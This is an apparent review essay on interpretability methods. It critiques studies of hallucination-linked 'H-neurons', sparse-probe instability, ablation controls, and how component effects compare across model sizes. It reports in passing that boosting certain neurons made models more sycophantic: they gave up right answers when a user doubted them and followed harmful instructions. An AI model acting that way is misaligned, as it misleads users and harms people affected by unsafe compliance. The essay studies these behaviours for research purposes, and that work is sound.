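In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from a model to each of a set of trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions for which all ten answers were right, and 1,000 for which all ten were wrong and none was an admission of ignorance. For each neuron, they divided the norm of its contribution by the norm of its layer's whole output, and averaged this ratio over the answer's tokens. They then trained a sparse probe to detect false answers from these averages.

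The probe gives each neuron a weight, and a penalty pushes most weights to zero. Neurons that keep a positive weight are called "H-neurons". They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons in six models. Gemma-3-4B, for example, had about 35 among its 348,160 neurons. With these neurons, the probe classified 70% to 84% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for probes that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

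For the causal test, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They didn't measure the rate of false trivia answers. They expected the neurons to promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and measured four forms of it:

- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- accepting false information given in the prompt
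- abandoning a right answer when the user doubts it
- following harmful instructions.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, compliance rose over the whole range by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Some curves went up and down, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to give in to a doubtful user rose and then fell.

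These results support premises 1 and 2 for compliance. Premise 3 remains untested, because Gao and colleagues used random neurons only as a baseline for detection and report no results from scaling them. This matters because general damage could raise some of the scores by making the model fail to detect a false premise or keep a right answer. Damage is less likely to make the model better at choosing the answer that a misleading text supports, so the rise on that test is the best evidence of a more specific effect.

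They didn't test premise 4 independently either. They tuned the probe's penalty for good detection and for good trivia performance when the H-neurons were suppressed. This favours sets of neurons that are safe to remove, but it covers only trivia questions and doesn't measure the damage from tripling the neurons' activations.

### A retest on wrong answers

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar probes in five models of three to eight billion parameters on six subjects: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgements and security flaws in computer code. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on, but only 0.563 on other subjects.

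They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different subjects. The tasks also differed in form, which could explain part of the drop. The finance task was to judge whether a phrase was positive or negative, and a wrong answer there is hardly a hallucination. On tasks with few possible answers, a probe may also learn which answer the model is giving. If most errors are "yes" in one task and "no" in another, such a probe trained on the first would do worse than guessing on the second. In one model, the probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, which fits this explanation.

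Vaddi and Vaddi then scaled the selected neurons in three models and counted wrong answers on 200 new questions per subject. Zeroing the neurons for a subject raised the error rate on that subject by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling them lowered it by 0.06 points. Both changes are tiny and the opposite of those expected if the neurons caused errors. Scaling random neurons had almost no effect.

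The p-value of 0.316 implies a standard error of about 0.19 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.6. Premises 1 and 2 therefore fail for wrong answers on these tasks, at least for any effect large enough to matter in practice. A smaller effect on the logits could still exist.

Unlike the original study, Vaddi and Vaddi's retest did not restrict the training data to questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and it measured a neuron's contribution without dividing by the layer's output. It may therefore have selected different neurons than the original method would.

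### Why sparse probes choose arbitrary neurons

A sparse probe can detect a real signal even if its selection of neurons is almost arbitrary. Suppose neurons A and B rise and fall together, and the probe must place a total weight of 2 on their shared signal. The usual sparsity penalty, L1, adds up the sizes of the weights, so it is 2 whether A has all the weight or each neuron has a weight of 1. If A happens to fit the training data slightly better, training will tend to put all the weight on A, but a different sample of questions could shift it to B.

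An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, so a weight of 2 on A gives a penalty of 4, while a weight of 1 on both A and a correlated neuron gives 2. An L2 probe therefore spreads the weight over the whole cluster of correlated neurons. If the L1 and L2 probes rank very different neurons highest, the L1 probe's short list probably contains representatives of larger clusters.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a five-step diagnostic in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They applied it to H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B, using trivia, biomedical questions and questions from web searches. In the table, the overlap of two sets is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one.

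| Step | What it measures | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation | Share of selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with an unselected one | Over about 30% | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| 2. Stability | Average overlap of selections from resampled training data | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| 3. Ranking | Share of selected neurons that an L2 probe also ranks at the top | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
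| 4. Intervention | Effect on accuracy, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No numerical threshold | Small effects |
| 5. Generality | Overlap of selections from different datasets or models | Near 0 | 0 to 0.29 |

The first three steps all produce a warning. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have such close partners, so H-neurons may be no more correlated than others. Even then, the selected neurons would not be unique. The stability result for trivia is an overlap of 0.47, which means that two selections of ten neurons each share only about six.

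Two neurons with correlated activations can have different write vectors, so one may promote false answers while the other has no relevant effect. A probe trained only on the sizes of their contributions can't distinguish them. If a cluster of neurons does have similar effects, zeroing one or two of them would leave most of the cluster working. An unstable selection therefore weakens the claim that these particular neurons matter and makes a small ablation effect harder to interpret.

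The probes themselves worked well on other datasets, with AUROC between 0.626 and 0.868. This does not necessarily contradict the 0.563 that Vaddi and Vaddi found, because all three datasets here consist of factual questions with open answers. Detection may carry over between similar tasks but not between very different ones.

### Reading the intervention results

Cavus and colleagues zeroed and doubled the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They tested 500 questions per condition with five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

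| Model and questions | Selected neurons zeroed | No intervention | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

If the selected neurons caused false answers, zeroing them should leave accuracy unchanged or raise it. Instead, zeroing them lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 and 1.9 points respectively. Since accuracy fell in both tests, the changes seem more likely to have mildly disrupted the models than to have adjusted how truthful they are. The neurons could also work best near their normal activity.

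Cavus and colleagues interpret the results as a significant causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. Their p-values (below 0.001 in Gemma and 0.026 in MedGemma) come from McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. They used it to compare suppression with no intervention, so it shows that zeroing these neurons changes accuracy, but not that it does so more than zeroing other neurons.

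The effect looks even smaller when compared with that of the random neurons. In Gemma, the random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from the selected neurons. In MedGemma, they raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than the selected neurons caused. A loss of 0.9 points is only four or five questions in 500. Supporting premise 3 would require testing the selected neurons directly against many random sets. Premise 4 is also open, because Cavus and colleagues didn't measure general capabilities.

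### A more stable selection

Combining L1 and L2 penalties can reduce the problem of correlated clusters. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* to find neurons linked to errors in academic references written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. This left 30 to 224 neurons for each part of a reference, out of about 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold.

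The table shows the share of references with each part correct after they scaled the neurons for that part.

| Part | Zeroed | No intervention | Quadrupled | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 82.8% | 76.3% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 23.7% | 17.5% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 46.5% | 48.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 35.1% | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI (an identifying code) | 55.2% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

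Zeroing the neurons raised accuracy on titles and authors by more than 6 points, as expected if the neurons cause errors. It barely changed accuracy on DOIs and lowered it on years and venues. Quadrupling the neurons' activations lowered accuracy on every part of the citation, but the paper reports no equivalent boost of random neurons. Boosting the title neurons also reduced accuracy on authors from 17.5% to zero and on DOIs from 54.6% to 2.4%. Much of the effect was therefore probably general damage to the model.

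Zeroing at most a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million should do almost nothing, yet in this study's random control it lowered the score on titles by 16 points. Each condition had only about 100 references, so sampling noise may be large. Comparing the selected and random neurons across the five parts gave p = 0.062. The study offers some support for premises 1 and 2 on titles and authors, but a larger test is needed to confirm this.

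### How far the results conflict

Much of the disagreement over H-neurons may come from how each study scores a model that declines to answer. In Gao and colleagues' tests of false premises and harmful requests, declining counts as an improvement. Cavus and colleagues count it as incorrect, and Vaddi and Vaddi's scoring probably would too, because it compares each answer with the correct one.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly. After suppression, it answers 47 correctly, 40 incorrectly, and 13 with "I don't know". Accuracy has fallen by 3 points, but the model gives 10 fewer false answers. Suppressing a neuron that promotes guessing could produce this pattern, because the model wouldn't gain any missing facts but might answer "I don't know" more often. Cavus and colleagues' results don't separate refusals from false answers, so the drop in accuracy they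 found is compatible with both this explanation and mild damage.

Vaddi and Vaddi's null result is also compatible with a real effect on compliance. In several of their tasks, the model chose from fixed options, so it had little room to decline, and a greater willingness to answer needn't change which option it chooses. They also note that the original study measured over-compliance, not factual accuracy. But their result is evidence against describing H-neurons as a general cause of wrong answers, especially since one of the six subjects was trivia, where the original study found the neurons.

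To settle the question, researchers could run the compliance tests and the factual questions on the same model with the same neurons, and count right answers, false answers and refusals separately. They would also need to scale random neurons from the same layers over the whole range from 0 to 3. For future work, Cavus and colleagues suggest a stricter control that uses comparison neurons closely correlated with the selected ones. If scaling those neurons changed compliance just as much, the effect would belong to the correlated cluster rather than specifically to the neurons the probe picked.

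## Comparing results across models

Gao and colleagues found that scaling hallucination neurons changed compliance slightly less in larger models. The neurons may matter less in larger models, or the same test may only be weaker there. A researcher has to decide what to hold constant between the two models before testing which explanation is right.

### What two models can share

| What may be the same | Evidence it needs |
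|---|---|
| Index (for example, layer 5, head 1) | One model descends from the other, and intervening at that index has the same effect in both |
| Relative depth (layer divided by number of layers) | The component turns up at a similar depth in several training runs |
| Function | The components respond alike to varied prompts, including prompts that separate rival functions, and affect the output alike |
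| Number or share of components needed | One selection rule and one target score, applied to every model |
| Size of the effect | A score adjusted for each model's starting level, and controls from the same model |

A head's index doesn't identify the corresponding head in a separately trained model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's outputs.

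Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four ways two models can be alike. They may give the same outputs, use the same steps to reach them, hold the same information, or have individual components that do the same job. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. For example, two models that both answer "Mary" may reach that answer by different steps.

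### The same index before and after further training

Park and colleagues could compare heads by index because their reasoning models are derived from Qwen2.5-Math. They call a head "emergent" if it belongs to the later model's circuit but not to the original's. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they list 32 emergent heads after distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) and 19 or 20 after reinforcement learning, depending on the training data.

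A head can "emerge" in this sense just by crossing a threshold. To capture gradual change, they also divide each head's attribution score by the total for its model and compute

change = (share after − share before) / (share after + share before)

This measure runs from −1 to 1. A head whose share of the total grows from 0.1% to 0.3% gets a value of 0.5, but a head that grows from 0.001% to 0.003% gets almost the same value and still hardly matters. Because the shares add up to 1, when one head's share rises, others must fall even if their raw scores stay the same. It therefore helps to report the shares as well.

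Park and colleagues also used the shared index to locate heads that had emerged only later and scale them in the original model. The table shows the result for heads that emerged during reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems.

| Original 1.5B model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| Heads halved | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
| Heads multiplied by 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |

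If the heads simply support a skill, halving and boosting them should have opposite effects. Both interventions lowered the score on AIME, a hard math competition, and raised it on MATH. Sampling noise may explain part of this, since AIME 2024 has 30 questions and the drop from 13.3% to 3.3% is a difference of three questions. But the results are not evidence that these heads already had their later role in the original model.

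### Neurons that recur between training runs

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, the most favourable case for finding matching neurons. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens.

With thousands of candidates, some match will look good by chance. They therefore subtracted a baseline and averaged the result over the other four models:

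excess correlation = best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures of a layer's neurons

Mixtures of a layer's neurons carry much the same information as the layer but don't keep its neurons separate. If a neuron's best match scores 0.85 and the best mixture scores 0.30, the excess is 0.55, which passes the cut-off of 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. Neurons and their best matches also tended to lie at similar depths.

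The recurring neurons usually had a clear meaning, such as firing after a comma. Other models may still perform the functions of the remaining neurons by spreading each one over several neurons, which one-to-one matching would miss. But an important neuron in one model can't be expected to have a single counterpart in another.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search for recurring neurons at three training checkpoints of five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that recurred rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and over 80% of those that recurred at one checkpoint also recurred at the next. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. At the last checkpoint, 11.3% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, and 2.4% passed a cut-off of 0.6.

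They also report that zeroing the recurring neurons changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the rest. This control is hard to interpret because they describe it as zeroing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, which would almost certainly have a large effect. They may have zeroed only a smaller sample. Gurnee and colleagues found that recurring neurons tend to have large weights, so a fair control would zero the same number of neurons from the same layers, with weights of similar size.

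### Heads change while the method stays

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Even within one model, heads changed roles while performance on the tasks stayed stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the role of continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" moved from a head in layer 5 to one in layer 11.

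To check whether the method had changed too, they tested each step of the circuit for the Mary and John task. They ablated the heads thought to carry out a step, then divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. The result was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppressing heads together. This held for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, from the time the circuit formed to the end of training. This is good evidence that the models share a method on one simple task, with small variations such as the lack of duplicate token heads in the circuit of the smallest of these models.

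The rule for selecting heads may have made the circuits look more alike than they are. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues counted a head only if ablating it lowered the logit difference, and they report that copy-suppressing heads help Pythia by suppressing the wrong name, "John". Gupta and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads that work against the correct name in Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. These findings can both be true, because the selection rule excluded heads that work against the correct name.

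They also counted how many heads and MLP layers each model needed to reach 80% of its intact performance. Larger models tended to need more, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.60 to 0.90 across four tasks. But with only six model sizes, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one task met that threshold, which was completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Larger models also have more heads and MLP layers in total, so the number needed can rise even if the fraction needed falls.

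Heads that attend alike on one set of sentences can also have different functions. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help Pythia models tell apart two meanings of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, one head in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to "friendly". When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mostly to "of", so it was largely tracking the previous word. After the same change, several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to "friendly".

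In nine other training runs of the smaller model, attention to the informative word rose at about the same point in every run, but the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in roughly half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. A researcher with only one run of each model size could easily mistake this difference in layer for an effect of size.

### Why the same test differs between models

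Ablating five heads removes 3.5% of the 144 in GPT-2 small but only 0.5% of the 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B. If every head contributed equally to a behaviour, removing five would damage it about seven times as much in the smaller model.

**The starting score.** A loss of 7.5 points means more to a weak model than to a strong one. The usual remedy is

normalised effect = (intact score − ablated score) / (intact score − floor)

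where the floor is the score from guessing. On a test with four options, a fall from 40% to 32.5% removes half of a model's lead over guessing, while a fall from 85% to 77.5% removes an eighth. The ratio becomes unstable when the intact score is close to the floor, and it doesn't correct for a ceiling.

Normalising can also hide a difference in skill between models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures copying by giving a model 128 random tokens twice and subtracting its loss on the second pass from its loss on the first. This "induction gain" is 17.2 nats in Pythia-160M and 12.4 in Pythia-2.8B, but the smaller model copies worse, with a second-pass loss of 7.33 nats against 0.41 for the larger model. Its gain is larger only because its first-pass loss is so high. An ablation that halves the gain therefore does not indicate the same loss of skill in both models.

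**The dose.** Multiplying a head's output by α adds a push of

(α − 1) × length of the head's output / length of the residual stream

When a head's output is longer relative to the residual stream in one model than in another, a researcher can match either the multiplier α or the size of the resulting change to the stream, but not both. For example, if the output is 4% as long as the stream in one model and 0.5% in another, setting α = 3 changes the stream by 8% of its length in the first model and 1% in the second. An 8% change in the second model would need α = 17, which probably takes the head far outside its normal range.

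In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use, several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, has 28 heads per layer and four such sets. Zeroing one head's output removes only that head, but changing its keys affects all seven heads that share them. Rivière and Trott disabled heads by zeroing their query and key matrices, which makes a head attend equally to every available position. In Pythia, this affects only the chosen head because each head has its own keys. In a grouped model, they would have to zero only the queries to keep the change to one head.

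In models with expert layers, only the experts that the router chooses contribute on a given token. In the model that Goodfire tested, those experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. Ablating a random control set may therefore look harmless because most of its neurons were idle. Control neurons should come from experts that the router chooses as often as those containing the tested neurons, and papers should state whether a percentage is of all neurons or only those in use.

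### A procedure

1. Choose prompts that every model can handle, and report how many prompts this rule excludes for each.
2. Rerun one selection rule on the discovery data of each model. Carry over a list of indices only when one model descends from the other.
3. Remove sets of increasing size and plot the whole curve twice, once against the number of components and once against the share. For boosts, plot the score against the measured push as well as α.
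4. Report the raw effect and the normalised one. If they rank the models differently, the starting scores are affecting the comparison.
5. Draw matched controls within each model and compare how far S exceeds them. The same control result isn't a fair reference for two models if one of them is more fragile.
6. Where several training runs of one size exist, test more than one. The variation between them shows how much two models can differ without any difference in size.

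Results can also differ between models of similar size. In the study of circuits in five models with two to four billion parameters, circuits of heads and MLP blocks showed some specificity in the two Gemma models under one scoring method, and almost none in the other three models.

### Weaker effects in larger models

An ablation may do less damage in a larger model because larger models are more redundant, as people often infer, or because the test removed a smaller part of the mechanism. Rivière and Trott's results show that these explanations are hard to tell apart.

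The researchers measured how well distances between a model's representations of a word predicted people's judgements of how related its meanings were. The final R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.15 in the 14-million-parameter model and 0.524 in the 410-million-parameter one. They disabled two chosen heads in the smaller model, singly and together, and selected six in the larger. In each model, they also used control heads from the same layers.

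| | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 24 | 384 |
| Extra loss of R² compared with controls | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Extra loss as a share of the intact score | 21% | 0.7% |

The effect is 30 times as large in the smaller model on both measures, so the different starting scores can't explain the gap. The share of heads removed might explain part of it. The three removals in the smaller model covered 5.6% of its heads on average. If six of the larger model's 384 heads were removed, that is 1.6%, and an effect proportional to the share removed would be 3.6 times smaller than in the smaller model. But in their discussion, Rivière and Trott refer to ablating a single head in the larger model, which is 0.26% and would make the effect about 21 times smaller. This leaves a factor of about 8 unexplained if six heads were removed, or 1.4 if one was.

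The figures in the smaller model's column also appear to come from its best layer, while those in the larger model's column are averages over layers. In the larger model's last layer, which was its best, the chosen heads had no more effect than the controls. The damage was clearest in the first 12 layers and had faded by the end. This is some evidence for redundancy, because it suggests that later layers recovered the information by another route.

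Wang's study allows a more direct test because it used the same rule to select heads in every model, taking the five that attended most strongly to the token to be copied. Wang also used the weights alone to group each model's heads into communities, based on how well the directions written by one head match those read by another. The table shows the share of the induction gain lost after mean-ablating each of three sets: the five heads, the rest of the community that contained most of them, and the whole community.

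| Model | Five heads as a share of all heads | Loss without the five | Loss without the rest | Loss without the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.5% | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.3% | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7% | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.5% | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.5% | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

Within the GPT-2 family, removing the five heads has much less effect in larger models. The smaller share of heads removed can't fully explain this, because Pythia-2.8B lost 41.3% of its gain with 0.5% of its heads removed, while GPT-2 medium lost 4.7% with 1.3% removed.

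The other columns suggest that some heads in GPT-2 medium act as backups for others. With the rest of the community already removed, removing the five heads reduced the gain by a further 18.0 points (93.4 − 75.4), nearly four times the reduction in the intact model. If the five heads simply contributed a small part of a large sum, the two reductions would be about the same. GPT-2 small shows the opposite pattern, which would be expected if its heads worked in a chain. Removing its five heads reduced the gain by 60.8 points in the intact model and by 21.8 after the rest had been removed. The test is inconclusive in Pythia-2.8B, where removing the rest left almost no gain to lose. In GPT-2 large, removing the whole community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so general damage may account for much of the result.

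Wang ran the same test on a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, but random sets of heads destroyed up to 97.1% of its gain. Wang treats that result as a caveat, not evidence. This illustrates why controls have to come from the model under test.

Pythia-2.8B posed another problem for the controls. Its community of 443 heads took up over half of each of 17 layers, which left too few other heads there for a separate layer-matched set. Wang filled the gaps with 222 heads from the community itself. This control destroyed 90.5% of the gain, but the shared heads may be the reason. A control of 443 heads from outside the community destroyed 2.9%, but they were chosen without regard to layer, so this comparison doesn't control for depth. One solution would be to test a random subset of the community, small enough that every layer has enough heads outside the community to match it. Even a well-controlled result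 would be poor support for the claim that a *few* heads mediate copying, since the community makes up 43% of the model's heads.

Park and colleagues' results also varied with model size. Zeroing about five to ten reasoning heads lowered all four scores in the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model but raised three of the four in the 7-billion-parameter one, including AIME 2024 from 40.0 to 53.3. Zeroing the heads for trivia questions reduced every score to zero in the smaller model but changed scores by at most 10 points in the larger one. The larger model has 784 heads and the smaller has 336, so zeroing the same number removes less than half as large a share of the larger model's heads. The larger model also started from higher scores, and its gain on AIME is only four questions. For these reasons, the comparison provides little evidence about redundancy.

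Larger models need more neurons to keep their loss near normal, but these neurons make up a smaller share of the total. inneratom-ai kept only the most active neurons on each token in 23 models and recorded how many each model needed to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose within the other dense families, by factors of 6.1 in Qwen3, 2.3 in OLMo and 1.4 in Granite.

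Part of this rise may reflect a stricter test for larger models, which usually have lower losses. A 2.9% increase is 0.087 nats for a model with a loss of 3 but 0.058 nats for one with a loss of 2. Still, removing 100 of these neurons would remove 0.7% of those needed in the smallest Gemma model and 0.03% in the largest. Removing a fixed number of neurons should therefore have a weaker effect in larger models, unless a few of those neurons have unusually strong roles. Some do, such as the one or two neurons that carried about a quarter of the true-or-false verdict in models with seven to nine billion parameters.

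When a study removes the same number of components from each model, a larger model loses a smaller share of its components. That is a simpler explanation for a weaker effect than redundancy, which needs separate evidence. Such evidence exists for copying in GPT-2 medium, but a larger model isn't always more redundant. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal shares by removing heads worth the same 0.5 of the logit difference from each Pythia model. On the Mary and John task, the largest model compensated least.
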